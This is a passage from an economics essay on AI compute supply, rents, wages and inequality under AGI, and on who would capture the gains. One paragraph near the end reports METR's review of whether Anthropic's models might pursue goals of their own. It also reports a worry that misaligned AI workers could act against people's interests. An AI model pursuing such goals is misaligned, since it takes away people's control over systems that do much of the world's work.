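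These measures would leave few chips idle. If a lab finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for 12% of the time before the next arrived, and a 90-day wait for about 75%. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and safety researchers could use the new one immediately. During the six-week training delay, Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short to make AI development safe.

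A ban on frontier training would have a much larger effect. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic use 60% of their compute for training and research, close to the split Patel describes. At the end of 2026 they would have about 10 of the world's roughly 60 gigawatts, so a ban would free about 10% of all compute. If they had 100 of 200 gigawatts in 2028, a ban then would free 30%. With an elasticity of 0.7, rents would fall by 14% in the 2026 case and 40% in the 2028 case. The larger fall would cut a $3 rent to $1.80, just below full cost.

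Nvidia could get into trouble before the data centers do. 艾小智 (2026) warns in *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* that a limit on training compute would weaken the case for buying new chips, while Nvidia's commitments to buy memory have grown 134% in three months to $279 billion.

### Export controls and local surpluses

Export controls can create spare capacity in one country and a shortage in another. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting compute in other countries. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to do this.

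Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is the computing power of about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

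Parekh expects the rule to make more chips available in the United States in the short term. The 300 megawatts already on offer to new tenants are only about 0.5% of the world's compute, but they are about half as much as Nvidia and its partners are opening for shorter contracts, so they could lower rents for those contracts. Chinese companies would still want the compute they had lost. Low rents in Texas could therefore coincide with a severe shortage in China, and would be weak evidence that the world had built too much compute.

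### Is "surplus or AGI" a complete list?

This example uses made-up probabilities to show how the two outcomes affect each other. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it does, the chance of a surplus by then is 25%, because AGI makes chips more valuable. If it doesn't, the chance of a surplus is 50%.

| | AGI by 2030 | No AGI by 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surplus by 2030** | 7.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
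| **No surplus by 2030** | 22.5% | 35% | 57.5% |

Someone who became certain that AGI was coming by 2030 would lower their estimate of the chance of a surplus from 42.5% to 25%. But someone who thinks AGI will probably need very few chips might start at 53% and raise their estimate to 60%. People can therefore agree about when AGI will arrive and disagree about whether it will be good for chip owners.

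In both versions, the chance of neither outcome is 35%. Someone who assumes that the boom must end in either a surplus or AGI sets that chance to zero, so they would have to expect a surplus if they doubted that AGI was near. The table's end date also matters, since a surplus followed by AGI in 2035 would count as "surplus, no AGI" in this table but as both outcomes in one that ran to 2040.

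## Who would gain and lose from AGI?

If AGI can do someone's job, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than AGI would cost for the same work. Chip rents would then affect wages as well as the profits of data center owners. Suppose AGI needs two chip-hours to do an hour of someone's work. The ceiling on that person's hourly wage would fall from $20 to $4 if the rent per chip-hour fell from $10 to $2, which is close to the full hourly cost of a modern chip.

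The real ceiling would be higher, because the employer would also have to pay the lab that made the model and perhaps someone to check the work. If these costs added $10 an hour, the ceilings would be $30 and $14. A minimum wage could not raise the ceiling, because if AGI did the work for $4 an hour, most American employers would use it rather than pay a person the federal minimum of $7.25.

Without AGI, cheap compute helps nearly everyone who uses it. An accountant with cheaper software can serve more clients and still does the parts of the job that AI can't. With AGI, cheaper compute also lowers what the accountant can charge.

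AGI would also make many goods cheaper, so each dollar of wages would buy more than it does now. Suppose a worker's wage falls from $20 to $4, and AGI cuts prices by 90% for half of what the worker spends money on, while housing and everything else cost the same. What used to cost $20 would then cost $11, and the $4 wage would buy about a third of it. Prices would have to fall by 80% on average for the worker to be no worse off.

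### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle in the long run. He joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council the same year. He assumes that AI, given enough compute, will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work with robots, and that the supply of compute will keep growing without limit.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work. The wage for work that computers also do is

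wage = A × compute needed to do the person's work

Here A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. In the example above, A is $10 or $2 and the compute needed is two chip-hours. People who do supplementary work earn less than the formula gives, because companies would otherwise automate it. Wages don't fall to zero, because a person who does the job frees two chips for other work, and A never falls below some positive level.

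Labor's share of income does fall toward zero as compute grows. It can be at most H / (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all human work and Q is the supply of compute. At two chip-hours per hour of work, the roughly 500 billion chip-hours estimated earlier for 2028 would equal the work of 125 million full-time workers. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, who could still receive up to 97% of the combined income from labor and compute. If compute kept growing 11-fold every three years, that limit would fall to 50% about four years later and to 10% about three years after that. Better algorithms would shorten these periods by reducing the number of chips each job needs.

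Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a region without AGI and worked as they used to, producing as much per person as before. If that were more than their wages in the AGI economy, they would already be working that way in a competitive market. Total wages therefore can't be lower than they were before AGI, although translators or programmers could still earn much less than they do now. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if workers also need other scarce resources, such as land, for which they would have to compete with AGI.

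The path to this outcome depends on how scarce compute is when AI learns to do a job. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If it is plentiful, they automate each job as soon as a model can do it, and pay can drop suddenly. A surplus of compute would therefore be most dangerous for workers if it came just as AGI arrived.

### Can wages rise and then collapse?

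*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier result. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As AI improves, machines take over harder tasks. This raises productivity, which makes the tasks only people can do more valuable, but it also pushes more people into those tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers by making human work scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances compared with investment.

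Wages can reach their lowest level before AI can do every task. In the model, labor stays scarce only while the share of tasks that machines can do is below K / (K + L), where K is the amount of work all machines can do and L is the amount all people can do. The simulations start with K at 4.6 times L. Without further investment, wages would therefore reach that level once machines could do 82% of tasks, because too many people would be competing for the other 18%.

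| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising as output grows by 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do every task |
| AGI in five years | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at first, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to grow again around year nine |

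The model's starting values imply a large fall in pay. If a worker and the job's machines produce $100 of output at the start, the worker gets $66. After full automation, the worker would get about $23 for the same amount of work. Output would meanwhile grow by 18% a year, and nearly all of the growth would go to the owners of machines.

Restrepo is more optimistic because workers in his model produced everything without compute or other machines before AGI, so they could go back to working that way without losing anything. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers need machines. Full automation would let those machines do any job, which would raise their rent from $34 to about $108, more than the $100 that they and the worker produce together. A region without AGI could therefore keep its old wages only if its people owned the machines.

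Scarce natural resources could make the outcome worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. If society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest, wages could keep growing even when AI was able to do everything.

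### What do US incomes and jobs show so far?

Labor's share of US income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure and the lowest in a series that began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A measure that covers the whole economy puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

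Most of the decline in workers' share of US national income came before AI could do much office work. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so it had already fallen at least seven points by 2010.

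The AI boom may have contributed to the 2026 drop in labor's share without replacing any workers. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter. Such figures are usually annual rates, which would make the increase a little over 1% of GDP, enough to account for the 0.9-point fall in labor's share since the first quarter. Some of the increase probably went to Nvidia, Micron and other companies that charged high prices for scarce chips. A surplus of compute would shrink those profits and could raise labor's share even if wages didn't rise.

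The evidence on white-collar jobs points more directly to AI but is still ambiguous. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly stopped hiring instead of laying people off.

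The report names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began when AI models were far less capable than they are now, and after a rise in interest rates that also discouraged hiring. The pre-pandemic trend might not have continued even without AI. Pay that fell in the jobs AI does well, and fell further when AI became cheaper, would be better evidence for a wage ceiling.

### Which companies would keep the profit?

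Profits have already shifted within the AI industry. According to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, chip companies earned most of the profits in 2023, while memory makers made almost nothing from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and labs sold AI for less than it cost to run. By August 2026, memory makers were keeping more of the profit than TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips, and the labs' revenue was several times their compute costs. SpaceX then took part of the labs' gains by charging them high rents.

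| Who might keep the profit | Why | What could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory makers | New factories take years to build | New factories, or chips that labs design themselves |
| Clouds | They own data centers that already work | A surplus of compute |
| Labs | Their models earn more from each chip | Rivals and open-weight models |
| Companies that use AI | AI is worth more to them than it costs | Competitors that use the same AI and cut prices |
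| Their customers | Competition lowers prices | One lab or company with no serious rivals |

Dylan Patel expects the labs to gain the most power. Training costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so the largest lab can spread the cost over the most users. The lab with the best model can also pay more for scarce chips. If models learn from their users and help design later models, the leading lab could pull further ahead.

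A leading lab might even stop selling its best AI. If a trading firm can earn $200 million a year from AI running on a megawatt of compute, it might pay the lab $100 million. But a lab that could earn $300 million by using the same compute for its own research would have no reason to sell. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the number of AI workers a frontier lab can run is growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab with 10 million AI workers would have a billion two years later.

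So far, no lab has kept its lead for long. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Dwarkesh Patel says the three leading labs have swapped places every few months, perhaps because researchers change jobs and ideas leak. Michael Burry expects AI to become a commodity, with the cheapest producer selling the most. He argues that if AI replaces a $500 software license with a $50 one, competing companies all save the same amount and none gains an advantage. Anthropic's large price cuts in 2026 also fit his prediction that AI will become a commodity.

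Open-weight models make it easier to compete with the labs, but new companies still depend on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud services, as Marciniak points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). If compute is scarce, competition between labs could therefore shift profit to chip owners rather than to customers. Korinek and Suh think compute might earn very high returns, perhaps for a long time, and then no more than other kinds of capital once companies have built enough of it.

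History suggests that customers would get nearly all of the benefit. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only a small share of the value of their innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) puts the share at 2.2%, a little below Harford's 3.7%. Nordhaus reached this figure by estimating that innovators kept about 7% of the value in the first year, and that their extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied them. At that rate, they would keep less than 1% after ten years.

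Nordhaus thought investors in the 1990s had overlooked this. If Internet and computer companies could keep 90% of the value they created, that would justify a rise of about $6 trillion in their market value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. His estimated rates justified a rise of only $400 billion.

AGI might break the pattern. A competitor can copy a new drug or website once and sell it to everyone, but each hour of an AGI's work takes compute, so a competitor that copied an AGI would also need many chips. And if AGI speeds up research, a lab could use it to improve its model faster than others could copy it.

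Dylan Patel's figures suggest that labs already keep more than 7% of the value from some customers. He guesses that the trading firm Jane Street may earn $300–500 million a year from a megawatt of AI. If Jane Street pays the lab $100 million and the lab pays $13 million for the compute, the lab keeps between 17% and 29% of the value, before the cost of staff and training, and Jane Street still keeps most of it. But trading firms are unusual customers, and part of their profit comes from other traders' losses.

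### Would the owners of capital end up with everything?

Most households would share in AGI's profits only if they owned part of the companies that earned them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow without limit. The essay revises the French economist Thomas Piketty's theory that wealth becomes more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns.

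Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so extra machines were of little use without extra workers. As rich people bought more machines, each new one earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited inequality. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit.

The essay measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The US figure could go above 0.75, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would gain little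 from AGI, and because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small investors.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. If capital earns 20% a year, a family that saves 90% of that return would see its wealth grow by 18% a year, while a family that saves half would see its wealth grow by 10%. If both started with the same amount, the first family would have about eight times as much wealth as the second after 30 years.

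Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown by bringing modern machines to workers who had few of them, but investors would have little reason to send machines there if the machines worked equally well without people. Selling minerals or land would not make up for the loss, since natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that labor's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. Capital would take everything only if human labor became worthless in every task or investment stayed profitable however many machines there were. Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes the second condition hard to meet, because it makes chips obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn at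 least 33% a year, forever. Otherwise, capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

We can test this objection with Korinek and Suh's model. In their simulations, machines lose 10% of their value a year and earn 50% after full automation. If they lose 30% instead, growth slows from 18% to 8% a year, and it would stop if they earned less than 34%. Albrecht is therefore right that the result depends on how much machines earn, but obsolescence alone doesn't rule out Trammell and Patel's conclusion.

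Ben Thompson objects to the essay's politics in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he doubts that today's property laws would survive in a world where AI could do everything. He also notes that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines took over most farming. The comparison with farming is weak if AGI can do the new work too, although people may still prefer human teachers, waiters or musicians. His point about property is stronger, because shares are worth something only if courts and governments enforce their owners' rights.

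Every gain described here also assumes that people stay in control of the AI systems, and neither labs nor evaluators treat that as certain. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, which would not be true of AGI. Dwarkesh Patel worries that if two labs run most of the world's AI workers, a flaw in those systems' goals could turn most of the world's labor against people's interests. Owning shares in the labs would not protect people in that case.

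### How could people share the gains?

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, so the tax would discourage less saving.

Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying the tax. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of the return, a machine has to earn 10% before anyone will invest in it. Companies then buy fewer machines, and workers who use machines produce and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less. The objection is strongest before full automation. Afterward, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages no longer depend on how many machines there are, though the tax would still slow growth.

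A country that raised its tax on capital when others did not would also lose investment much faster than it would today. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new money into the other country, they will have twice as much there after about ten years. With a return of 100%, this takes one year.

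Governments could instead pay everyone an equal income from a flat tax on spending. Because the tax takes the same percentage whenever people spend, it doesn't discourage saving. Americans spend roughly two-thirds of a $32 trillion GDP, so a 10% tax would raise about $2.1 trillion, or around $6,000 per person a year. If AGI tripled the economy, the same tax could fund $18,000 per person a year. However, the richest families would still own most of the capital, which would give them a great deal of political power.

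Restrepo suggests that the public could own compute, much as some countries own their oil, and share the income. This would give people a stake in whatever replaced their work, but they would also bear the losses if there was a surplus. A government that bought chips at 2026 prices might find a few years later that the chips earned barely enough to cover their electricity. A stake in many kinds of companies would be safer, because it would still pay if the profit moved from chip owners to labs or their customers.

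The right policy also depends on how long people need help. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes Korinek and Suh's scenarios and, because their outcomes differ so much, recommends policies that can adapt. Workers might need support for about a decade after a burst of automation, until wages recovered, but after full automation they would need another source of income permanently.
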